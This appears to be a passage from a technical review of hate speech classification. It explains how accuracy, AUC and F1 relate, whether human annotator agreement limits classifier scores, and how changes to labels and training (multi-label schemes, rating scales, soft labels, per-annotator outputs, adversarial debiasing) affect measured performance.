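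Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC can't be converted into F1 without more information. *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen other post. It measures only how well the classifier ranks posts, whereas F1 also depends on the score above which the classifier labels a post hateful. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, AUC was 0.79 to 0.81 for hate speech and 0.85 to 0.87 for offensive language.

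Balanced accuracy does use a fixed cutoff, but it doesn't depend on how common hateful posts are. Suppose a classifier finds 55% of hateful posts and labels 85% of other posts correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If 300 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it finds 165 of them and wrongly labels 105 other posts as hateful, so hateful F1 is 0.58. If only 6% are hateful, as in Davidson's full dataset, it finds 33 of 60 and wrongly labels 141 others as hateful, so hateful F1 is 0.28.

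## Does human agreement limit how well a classifier can score?

A classifier can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although human disagreement does limit scores in other ways. Many researchers assume that human agreement is an upper limit, which would mean a low maximum score for classifiers that choose between hateful, abusive and normal. For example, the annotators who sorted posts into hate, offensive and neutral for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50.

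### The source of the claim

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for evidence that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform. They quote six language processing papers that state this assumption without citing a source, and a professional search service could not find one either. One of the papers, by Resnik and Lin, words it more carefully, calling agreement the upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". With unreliable labels, a test may fail to distinguish a good classifier from a very good one, but both could still score higher than the annotators' agreement with each other.

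Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems that had scored higher than human agreement. Their median score was 0.84, against a median agreement of 0.75. Most of the comparisons set a system's F1 against the annotators' kappa, on the grounds that the two are equal when chance agreement is close to zero. Chance agreement is often that low when annotators mark phrases in medical notes, but not when they sort posts into three classes.

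### Annotators, majority labels and models

Suppose three annotators have to choose between hateful and abusive. Each gives the right label on 80% of posts, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of posts. The majority label is right when at least two of the three annotators are right, which happens on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of posts. A model that is always right therefore matches the majority label on 89.6% of posts.

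| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators | 68.0% |
| A fourth, equally good annotator and the majority label | 73.8% |
| A perfect model and one annotator | 80.0% |
| One of the three annotators and the majority label | 84.0% |
| A perfect model and the majority label | 89.6% |

The perfect model scores more than 20 points above the annotators' agreement with each other. Random mistakes in the majority label still limit its score, because no model can predict them. Using more annotators raises that limit to 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

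Comparing a model's score on majority labels with the 68% agreement between two annotators makes the model look too good. The fourth annotator is no better than the other three but scores 73.8% on the majority labels, and a model that was right on only 73% of posts would still score just above 68%. Comparing the model with the three annotators' 84% makes it look too bad, because each of them helped choose the majority label.

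The figures for *HateXplain* are similar. Its annotators split two to one on 48.7% of the training posts, so two annotators agreed on about 67.5% of posts and an annotator matched the majority label on about 83.8%. The BERT classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels matched 69.1% of those in the test set. This is slightly above the agreement between two annotators, but perhaps below what a fourth annotator would have scored. The 73.8% in the example is only a rough guide, because *HateXplain* has three labels and its annotators' mistakes are probably not independent.

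Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid both unfair comparisons. They leave out one annotator at a time, then score the model and that annotator against the others. In the example, a perfect model would match each remaining annotator on 80% of posts, while the left-out annotator, or a model no better than the annotators, would match them on 68%. On nine of ten datasets, at least one language model passed the test with some prompt, although the test makes an allowance for models being cheaper than people.

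Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version, *AltRA-Test*, that works even if different people labelled different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin, which by default allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 with the best prompt for each. In many of those cases agreement rose, which could not happen if human agreement limited how well a model can score.

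### Two camps

Annotators can disagree because of random mistakes, but some seem to disagree because they have different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than abusive. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of annotators are strict and 40% are lenient. Two-thirds of the posts fall between their thresholds, so strict annotators call them hateful and lenient ones call them abusive. A randomly chosen pair has one strict and one lenient annotator 48% of the time. Pairs therefore disagree on 0.48 × 2/3 = 32% of posts and agree on 68%, as before.

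Adding annotators now has a different effect. With three, the majority label is hateful on 65% of the in-between posts, and with 101 it is hateful on about 98%. The label becomes stable, but only because strict annotators outnumber the others. If 40% of the available annotators had been strict, the majority label would have been abusive on nearly all of these posts.

If the lenient annotators are reading the guideline correctly, a model that follows it perfectly matches the majority label on 57% of all posts with three annotators per post, and on only 35% with 101. Adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate when their mistakes are random, but here it makes that label wrong more often.

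A model that always chose the strict camp's label would also do well on the test by Omar and colleagues. On in-between posts, it would agree with a random annotator 60% of the time, whereas two random annotators agree only 52% of the time. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass without matching a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately if the data identify the groups.

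### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Having the same people label the posts again would distinguish the two examples. Annotators who make random mistakes would repeat their own label on 68% of posts, while annotators in the two camps would repeat theirs on all of them.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had bilingual crowdworkers label 96 English and German texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Half of the texts appeared in the other language the second time, but this did not make the labels less stable.

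*Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) measured the same thing for Slovenian tweets, which annotators sorted into four levels from acceptable to violent. The table compares both studies with the earlier result from *Consistency is Key*, which is in the first row.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement with others |
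|---|---|---|---|
| 50 contested tweets, offensive or not | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| 96 bilingual texts, hateful or not | 64.2% | 74.5% | 71% |
| Slovenian tweets, four levels | 79% | 88% | 57% |

The last column would be 100% if all disagreement were random and 0% if it all came from stable differences between annotators. On these tasks, well over half of the disagreement could have come from annotators being inconsistent. They could still have different thresholds, since each may waver on posts close to their own threshold. None of the three tasks asked annotators to separate hateful posts from abusive ones, where stable differences could matter more.

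Consistency also varied between people in the bilingual study, where one person repeated only 20% of their labels and another repeated 91.6%. With two options, 20% is much worse than guessing, so that person may have misread the answer buttons, whose order changed. Abercrombie and colleagues know of only one earlier result for a similar task, a kappa of 0.89 for closely supervised experts who labelled abusive language. Training and supervision may therefore remove much of the inconsistency.

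The majority label was more consistent than most individuals' labels, but it still changed for about 12% of the texts when the same people labelled them again, so a model that exactly predicted the second set of majority labels would match only 88.4% of the first set.

### F1 between two annotators

The formula for two annotators' agreement on a single class is the same as the formula for F1, so their agreement on the hateful class can be compared directly with a classifier's hateful F1. If both annotators label *a* posts hateful, only the first labels another *b* hateful, and only the second labels another *c* hateful, their F1 is 2a / (2a + b + c).

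Posts that neither annotator calls hateful do not enter this formula, but they affect kappa. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) pointed out that kappa approaches F1 as the number of such posts grows. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, illustrates this with *a* = 227, *b* = 31 and *c* = 50, which give an F1 of 0.85. Kappa is 0.68 if there are 192 other cases, but rises to almost 0.85 if there are about 40,000. Kappa for a rare class against everything else is therefore a reasonable approximation of F1. For a common class, kappa is lower than F1, so comparing a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa makes the model look better relative to the annotators than it is.

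Davidson and colleagues do not report F1 between annotators, but their vote splits allow a rough estimate. If three people labelled every tweet, 13 in every 1,000 tweets had three hateful votes and 37 had two. That gives 3 × 13 + 37 = 76 pairs of annotators who agreed on hateful and 2 × 37 = 74 pairs in which only one chose that label. If no other tweet had a hateful vote, F1 would be 152 / (152 + 74) = 0.67.

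This is an upper bound, because another 278 tweets were contested and had a different majority label. If half of those had one hateful vote, F1 between two annotators would be 0.30. An annotator's F1 against the majority label would be 0.56, partly because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Classifiers scored 0.40 to 0.51 on these majority labels, which under this assumption is between the two human figures. Individual annotators might therefore not have done much better than a classifier with a hateful F1 of 0.45.

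### Annotators and models on the same scale

Kralj Novak and colleagues calculated per-class F1 for annotators and models. They used English and Italian YouTube comments as well as the Slovenian tweets. Two people labelled most items. For each language, they trained a BERT-like model on all the labels, including conflicting ones, and tested it on a later random sample.

| Class | English: annotators | English: model | Italian: annotators | Italian: model | Slovenian: annotators | Slovenian: model |
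|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Inappropriate | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Offensive | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Violent | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The models beat the annotators in four of the 12 comparisons, came fairly close in most of the others, and did much worse on violent posts. Overall alpha was about 0.6, both between annotators and between annotators and models. Kralj Novak and colleagues conclude that annotator agreement "poses intrinsic limits" to performance and that the models cannot improve drastically.

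Their overall scores do not establish this, because a model can agree with annotators as often as they agree with each other and still have room to improve. When they reduced the Slovenian labels to acceptable or unacceptable, the annotators agreed with each other on 81% of tweets, and the model agreed with the annotators on 81%. If all the disagreement came from independent random mistakes, each annotator would be right on about 89% of tweets. A perfect model would match an annotator that often, so this model could still gain eight points. The real margin is probably smaller, because the annotators agreed with themselves 90% of the time, which means some of the disagreement was stable.

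They attribute the low scores on violent posts to a shortage of training examples. Violent posts were also rarer in the test sample than in the training data, which lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. This difference can't explain the Slovenian result, because the model's F1 for violent tweets was just as low on the training data (0.25).

The study does not test the distinction between hateful and abusive posts. Its "inappropriate" class is for vulgar language without a target, while "offensive" covers attacks on both groups and individuals, so many hateful and abusive posts would share that label.

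### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated data to test whether agreement between annotators limits classifier performance. Each item had one number, and annotators were more likely to label an item positive if its number was higher. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the two annotators, whose F1 with each other was 0.58.

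The model did better because it learned the general tendency and applied it consistently, while the annotators sometimes departed from it at random. Both annotators followed the same rule, which is equivalent to one person labelling everything twice, so a person's agreement with themselves doesn't limit the model's score either. Across the simulations, F1 between annotators and the model's F1 had a correlation of 0.48, so low agreement can predict a low model score even though it doesn't limit that score.

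Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more or less consistent, and hid part of the relevant information from the model. The model's score was still higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight exceptions occurred when the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in most of them the researchers had also made the model's predictions random.

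The model's advantage was larger when the two annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a threshold halfway between theirs. It then agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. This compromise helps the model's score, but if a guideline supports one of the two thresholds, the model mislabels some posts.

The simulations show that human agreement doesn't always limit a classifier's score, but they don't show how often real hate speech classifiers exceed that agreement. Richie and colleagues expect this to become more common as models improve. But their simulated classes were roughly equal in size, and a classifier given a single post may have much less of the relevant information than their model did.

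### Scores above human agreement

A model can also outscore people by learning patterns specific to one dataset's labels. In *HUME* (2025), El Assadi, Chung and colleagues had two people label 45 comments as toxic or not. The two agreed on 77.8% of the comments. People matched the dataset's labels on 73.3%, compared with 86.7% for the best model, a difference of only six comments. The model could also learn from the dataset's training labels, whereas the people had instructions the researchers based on the original task description. El Assadi and colleagues warn that apparently superhuman scores on datasets with low agreement may come from fitting quirks in the labels. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) makes a similar point about classifiers that outscore a reasonable model of a human.

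In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) generated data with known correct labels, added either random errors or errors that simulated annotators overusing one label, and trained a neural network on the result. With random errors, the network scored better against the correct labels than against the flawed ones, so the usual test against flawed labels understated its ability. When annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test could overstate its ability. If the data contained only a weak pattern to learn, this overstatement could occur even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treat as safe.

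*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) presents accuracy on aggregated human labels as a lower bound on accuracy on the true labels. The perfect model in the voting example fits this bound, scoring 89.6% on the majority labels and 100% on the true ones. But the bound fails if a model makes the same errors as the annotators. If the guideline supports the lenient camp, a model that always gives the strict camp's label matches 77% of the majority labels from three annotators but only 33% of the true ones.

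### Scoring against each annotator

A majority label leaves out the annotators who disagreed with it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that removes an estimate of the random variation in annotators' answers, then scores a classifier against the answer each annotator would usually give.

They estimated this variation from annotators who labelled the same item twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to a yes/no question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.176. If 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose usual answer is "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. The method then draws labels in these proportions and scores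 the classifier against them.

Gordon and colleagues applied it to 1.8 million comments labelled toxic or non-toxic for Jigsaw, a Google unit. The data included 100,696 repeated labels. They scored a real classifier and an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label. They do not report F1, so the last column gives F1 calculated from their precision and recall.

| Model and test labels | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
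|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, individuals' usual answers | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.60 |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.64 |
| Real classifier, individuals' usual answers | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.51 |

The oracle's recall of 0.494 means that about half of the times an annotator labelled a comment "toxic", most annotators did not find that comment toxic. The loss was much smaller on a task with clearer answers, where people chose which meaning a word had in a sentence and the oracle's accuracy was 99.7%.

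No classifier can achieve a higher accuracy than the oracle, but Gordon and colleagues describe all of the oracle's scores as upper limits, and a classifier can sometimes get a higher F1 by flagging comments that only a minority finds toxic. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, everyone finds five toxic, 40% of people find another ten toxic, and nobody finds the other 85 toxic. Flagging only the first five gives an F1 of 0.71 against individual judgements, while flagging all 15 gives 0.75. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could also get a higher AUC than the oracle, which only gives yes or no answers.

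The corrected scores also depend on the estimate of *p*. Estimating it with a method that needs no repeated labels would raise the oracle's F1 from 0.60 to 0.70. The researchers checked the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy score and the score based on those annotators' most frequent answers.

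A classifier that follows a written policy perfectly could also score poorly by this method, because the method measures how many people would agree with each decision. The figures apply to toxic and non-toxic comments, and no equivalent figures exist for hateful and abusive labels.

### Limits of the test set, the guideline and the task

A classifier's score on a fixed test set is limited by how well the posts' text predicts their recorded labels. Agreement between annotators does not determine this limit. Annotators agreed 68% of the time in both invented examples, but the best expected accuracy on the majority label of three annotators was 89.6% when they made random mistakes and 77% when they were split into two camps. The limit for hateful F1 can be much lower than for accuracy because the class is rare, as the formula for noisy test labels shows. The limit is higher if the annotators'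 errors follow patterns that a classifier can learn.

Human agreement need not limit a classifier's score when the classifier is tested against a fixed guideline. If the guideline's wording settles every case and the posts contain the necessary information, a classifier could in principle apply it correctly every time, even if annotators often misapply it. Majority labels would not show this, so the test would need labels that experts had checked against the guideline. Boguslav and Cohen mention measuring how well annotators agree with an adjudicator, who makes the final decision on each label. That would be a more relevant human benchmark than agreement between two annotators.

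If the guidelines don't specify which threshold to use, the task itself limits the score. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that groups in society may disagree irreconcilably about labels such as toxicity, and that a majority vote overrides minority groups. In the two-camp example, the best single label for each post agrees with only 73% of individual judgements. A better classifier can't raise that figure, because 40% of people would still reject the strict label on every in-between post.

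## Which changes to labels or training help?

Researchers have tried to reduce confusion between hateful and abusive posts by changing the labels, the annotation guidelines, the training method or the prompt. These changes may make annotators agree more or help a classifier find hateful posts, but they may also just replace the task with an easier one. If the test labels changed, a higher F1 doesn't show that the classifier improved, because the new labels change which predictions count as correct.

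### Separate questions instead of exclusive labels

Annotators can answer a yes-or-no question about each property, so that a post can be labelled both profane and hateful. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) did this with 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration in *It's Not Just Hate*. Their dataset, *Not Just Hate*, has four labels for rudeness and two, discrimination and hostility, for content that threatens values such as equality. A tweet can have any combination of labels, or none.

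| Label | Tweets | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 6,743 | 17% |
| Insults | 5,040 | 13% |
| Profanity | 4,074 | 10% |
| Character assassination | 3,436 | 9% |
| Discrimination | 10,437 | 26% |
| Hostility | 2,699 | 7% |
| None | 22,007 | 55% |

The tweets with any label have nearly two each on average, and one example has five. A one-label rule would have discarded the rest.

The ten student annotators trained until their Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.68, a high value for this kind of task, for two weeks in a row. They then met to settle every disagreement. The training may explain the high agreement better than the separate questions do, since no comparable group used exclusive labels.

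Agreement was much lower in the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, whose annotators also answered separate questions. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) lists a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for attacks on human dignity, 0.28 for calls for violence and 0.30 for vulgar or offensive language. Percentage agreement for these categories, calculated from another measure in the same list, was 83.5%, 98.5% and 89.5%, respectively. Kappa is low partly because few posts got a "yes", but annotators still disagreed about which posts those were, even with separate questions.

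The best classifier in *Not Just Hate* reached a macro F1 of 0.77. This can't be compared with scores on Davidson's or Founta's data because the tweets and labels differ. Bianchi and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other datasets, using those datasets' original labels. On HatEval, the best macro F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for an earlier model trained on HatEval itself. On the HateCheck sentences about immigrants, the best accuracy was 0.71, the same as for a BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets.

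The HatEval result is weaker evidence for the six labels than it looks. *Not Just Hate* has almost four times as many training tweets as HatEval, and HatEval's training data seems to prepare models poorly for its test set. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a Qwen3 model trained only on HatEval scored 0.56, while GPT5-mini scored 0.67 without being trained on HatEval. A fair test would train one classifier on all six labels and another on a single label for the same tweets.

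Finer labels also leave fewer examples of each kind. Bianchi and colleagues had annotators use separate labels for hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious threats or harassment, and threats to democracy. Each was too rare to train on, so they merged them into "hostility", which is still the rarest label. They acknowledge that annotators might have judged the tweets differently if asked about hostility directly. In *EkoHate*, adding a "contempt" label left hateful F1 almost unchanged.

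### Deciding the boundary in advance

A project that asks about hate in a separate question still has to define hate. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five decisions that a project should make when it writes the definition. The table applies them to the Belgian post from the first section ("Stuck behind another Belgian driver. Idiots, the whole country.").

| Decision for the project | What it settles for the Belgian post |
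|---|---|
| Which groups can be targets? | Whether nationality counts |
| Do socially dominant groups count? | Whether Belgians are dominant where the post appeared, and whether that matters |
| Does it matter who is speaking? | Whether a Belgian author would be exempt |
| What kind of reference to the group must the text contain? | The post names the nationality, which is enough |
| How serious must the possible consequences be? | Whether an insult is enough, or only incitement to hatred or violence |

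Deciding whether a post refers to a protected group helps most in separating hateful from abusive posts. "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech, because the text then connects the threat with the group. Annotators can look for that connection without guessing the author's motives.

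Many datasets leave these decisions to the annotators. Khurana and colleagues reviewed the definitions for 20 English datasets and found that 18 name the target groups, only six specify what kind of reference the text must contain, and none mentions the speaker.

They did not test whether the criteria improve agreement or F1. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a detailed guideline raised agreement far more than a short definition did, which suggests that settling such cases in advance would improve agreement. Some projects already use checklists. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, a tweet counts as offensive but not hateful if it uses an insulting word against a person or group outside the project's list of protected communities. Swearing for emphasis doesn't count as offensive.

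Even a full set of criteria leaves some judgement to the annotator. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, but the second is far more severe. Khurana and colleagues recommend discussing examples like these in the guideline, and accept that people will still judge such cases differently.

A strict guideline can also produce agreement on a definition that many people reject. *HateXplain* counts white people as possible targets of hate, while other projects exclude dominant groups. Two teams could therefore give opposite labels to the same insult to white people, each with nearly perfect internal agreement. Khurana and colleagues would choose the definition based on its purpose, so a platform protecting its users might choose a broader one than a police force looking for crimes.

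### Checking a classifier against its definition

Even with a clear definition, the classifier may learn something else. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, propose a way to check this:

1. Break the dataset's definition into parts, such as target groups, slurs, stereotypes and incitement to violence. Mark each part as included, excluded or not mentioned.
2. Label a set of simple test sentences with the same parts. They used HateCheck, and added sentences about men and white people and others that were offensive but not hateful.
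3. Train a classifier on the dataset and measure its accuracy on each part. Because the sentences are simple, they expected at least 80% on anything the definition covers.
4. Where the classifier fails, search the training data for related words, to see whether examples are missing or inconsistently labelled.

They applied this to six datasets, using two BERT-like models. Most of the classifiers failed on parts that their definitions explicitly mention.

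| Training data | Result on the test sentences |
|---|---|
| Davidson | Good on incitement to violence, but only average on incitement to hatred and group insults |
| Founta | Average on incitement to hatred and group insults, with many false alarms |
| *HateXplain* | Missed most of the hateful sentences |
| Waseem and Hovy | Poor on race and gender, the dataset's main subjects |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Good on violence, but missed much of the hate against the groups it covers |
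| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Good on most parts, but called insults to white people hateful although the definition excludes them |

The training data suggests some explanations. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, only 64 training tweets contain the word "black", and annotators labelled just 11 of them racist. In the Dynamically Generated dataset, 1,140 training posts contain the word "white". Of these, 746 are hateful, and many of the 1,140 express white superiority. The classifier may have learned to associate the word itself with hate.

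The classifiers also performed poorly on the abusive label. Those trained on Davidson's data labelled only about half of the 285 offensive sentences as offensive, and those trained on Founta's about 60%. When the researchers removed the abusive class from the training data, accuracy rose on most parts of the hateful definition, but that test contained only hateful and non-hateful sentences. In Kim's experiment, a classifier trained without the offensive class labelled 81% of offensive tweets as hateful.

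A classifier trained on tweets may fail this test even if annotators followed the definition, because HateCheck's short, artificial sentences are in an unfamiliar style. The best results came from the Dynamically Generated dataset, which also consists of posts written for research and shares some authors with HateCheck. The test also favors vague definitions, because a classifier can't contradict something the definition doesn't mention.

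### Scores on a scale

Another approach is to replace the classes with a score. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (2020), annotators answered several questions about each comment, and a *faceted Rasch model* combined their answers into an estimate of how hateful the comment is, adjusting for differences between questions and between annotators. This is a type of *item response model*, a method best known from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability while adjusting for hard questions and strict examiners.

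In a simplified version with yes-or-no questions, the probability *P* that an annotator answers yes depends on three numbers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − leniency of the annotator

A question is "difficult" if only very hateful comments get a yes. Suppose "Does it insult a group?" has a difficulty of −1 and "Does it call for violence?" has a difficulty of 3. A strict annotator has a leniency of −1 and a lenient one has a leniency of 1. For a comment with a hatefulness of 1, the strict annotator has a 95% chance of saying yes to the insult question, and the lenient one has a 73% chance. For the violence question, the chances are 27% for the strict annotator and 5% for the lenient one.

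In practice, the answers are known, and the model estimates the level of hatefulness that makes them most likely. If the strict annotator says a comment contains an insult but no call for violence, the estimate from those two answers is 0. The same answers from the lenient annotator give an estimate of 2, because that person only says yes to worse comments. Combining all four answers from the two annotators gives an estimate of 1.

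The model treats disagreement about thresholds as a measurable difference between people instead of as noise. But it gives each annotator only one leniency value, which doesn't fit someone who is strict about racism and lenient about sexism. A single scale also measures the severity of an attack better than the reason for it. A vicious personal insult may be worse than a mild ethnic one, yet most guidelines count only the ethnic insult as hateful.

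A moderator still needs a cut-off to decide whether to remove a comment. The example comment is hateful with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with 1.5. In the version that Khurana and colleagues used for *DefVerify*, about 26% of comments count as hateful. A higher cut-off would make the hateful class smaller and change F1, even if the comments and annotators' answers stayed the same.

### Merging the two labels

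If hateful and abusive posts are merged, classifiers no longer have to make the difficult distinction between them. In one experiment, *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) merges Davidson's hateful and offensive tweets into one class called "hate". With merged labels, classifiers reach F1 scores of 0.97 on *EkoHate* and 0.98 in Kim's experiment on Davidson's data.

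These scores are a poor measure of hate detection. The merged class contains 83% of Davidson's tweets, so a program that calls every tweet "hate" would get an F1 of 0.91. Only about 7% of the merged class was originally labelled hateful, so a moderator who wanted to remove hateful tweets but allow swearing would have to read about 14 tweets to find each hateful one.

Merging is reasonable if the moderator would treat both kinds of post in the same way. If not, it only postpones the decision.

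### Training on individual annotators' votes

Researchers can also keep the labels but use more of the information in them by training the classifier on soft labels, which are the proportions of annotators' votes for each label. Muhumuza and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to accuracy on *HateXplain*.

In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) trained a soft-label BERT model on the votes of 20 annotators who had labelled tweets as hate, offensive or normal. Five randomly assigned annotators had voted on each tweet. The model's cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted percentages are closer to the actual votes, was 0.76, compared with 0.97 for a group of BERT models trained on separate sets of votes and 1.24 for a similar group of Llama 2 models. They did not report cross-entropy for a model trained on majority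 labels, but they showed 36 people percentages from the soft-label model and a majority-label model. These people tended to find the soft-label model's percentages more reasonable.

Cross-entropy can improve without any change in F1. Suppose two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it abusive. A model that predicts 67% hateful and 33% abusive has a cross-entropy of 0.64 on that post, while one that predicts 95% and 5% has a worse score of 1.03. Both models label the post hateful, so their F1 is the same. The second in a series of competitions on learning from disagreement combined cross-entropy with F1, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes the third.

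In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used classifiers that predicted every annotator's label and then took a majority vote of the predictions. They tested these classifiers on the Gab Hate Corpus, whose 18 annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, and measured F1 against the unchanged majority labels.

| Training method | Hateful precision | Hateful recall | Hateful F1 |
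|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.573 |
| A separate BERT model per annotator | 0.640 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| One BERT model with a shared output layer | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.569 |
| One BERT model with an output layer per annotator | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.595 |

The last method raised hateful F1 by about two points and took only slightly longer to train than the ordinary classifier. In 1,000 posts with the corpus's usual share of hate (about 94 hateful posts), it would find 56 hateful posts instead of 65, but would wrongly flag 39 posts instead of 66. The ordinary classifier might have achieved some of that gain with a higher confidence threshold for labeling a post hateful.

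The method also helps identify doubtful predictions. Disagreement among the predicted votes, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the classifier was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A moderation system could send the posts with the most disagreement to a person for review.

These annotators decided only whether a post was hateful, so the gain may not carry over to a task with an abusive class. In Muhumuza and colleagues' experiment on *HateXplain*, separate outputs for annotators lowered accuracy on contested posts, possibly because some of those outputs had as few as 50 training posts.

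Grouping similar annotators would give each output more data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained one output per group. In datasets with only three annotators, each annotator had a separate output. The methods were tested on 12 *AfriHate* languages and the Gab Hate Corpus, again scored against majority labels. Average macro F1 rose from 0.61 with ordinary training to 0.74 with the best method.

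Much of that gain comes from ordinary classifiers that seem to have failed to train. On the Zulu data, the ordinary classifier scored 0.21, while labelling every tweet neutral would score about 0.23. On the Gab corpus, it scored 0.474, almost exactly the score for labelling every post "not hateful". Without these two datasets, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 6.3.

The Gab result also looks weak compared with the earlier study's. The ordinary classifier of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had a hateful F1 of 0.573, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.76. That is slightly higher than the best result Belay and colleagues got by grouping annotators on the corpus (0.74), although the language models and test posts differed. Belay and colleagues report no per-class F1, so the gain for hateful posts is unknown.

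### Training to separate the two classes

In *Separating Hate Speech and Offensive Language Classes via Adversarial Debiasing*, Yuan, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2022) designed a training method to separate hateful posts from offensive ones. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, together with a second network that takes DistilBERT's internal representation of a post and predicts whether the post is offensive or belongs to one of the other two classes. Training minimises the sum of both networks' errors, with double weight on the second network's error, which encourages DistilBERT to represent offensive posts differently from hateful ones.

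They compared this with ordinary training and with a simpler change that halves the weight of the offensive class. All three methods used training data with equal numbers of hateful, offensive and other posts. The test labels were the same for all methods.

| Test data | Ordinary: hateful recall, macro F1 | Second network: hateful recall, macro F1 | Halved weight: hateful recall, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
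| Davidson | 78%, 0.67 | 77%, 0.66 | 79%, 0.64 |
| Founta | 74%, 0.67 | 69%, 0.69 | 78%, 0.68 |
| HASOC, English | 83%, 0.37 | 73%, 0.47 | 87%, 0.42 |
| HASOC, German | 75%, 0.25 | 65%, 0.47 | 93%, 0.42 |
| HASOC, Hindi | 80%, 0.56 | 69%, 0.59 | 73%, 0.58 |
| GermEval, German | 50%, 0.53 | 56%, 0.56 | 64%, 0.53 |
| L-HSAB, Levantine Arabic | 79%, 0.48 | 78%, 0.49 | 82%, 0.52 |
| All seven combined | 77%, 0.63 | 79%, 0.65 | 82%, 0.63 |

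The second network raised macro F1 on every test set except Davidson's, but it found fewer hateful posts on six of the eight. With the weight halved, the classifier found more hateful posts than the second network on all eight, but its macro F1 was usually lower. Yuan and colleagues don't report F1 for the hateful class, so it's unclear from these figures which method handled that class best overall.

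To stop the classifier from relying on swear words, another version trained DistilBERT to make it harder for the second network to detect them in a post. Recall for hateful posts rose from 78% to 80% on Davidson's data but fell from 74% to 73% on Founta's, and macro F1 did not improve on either dataset.

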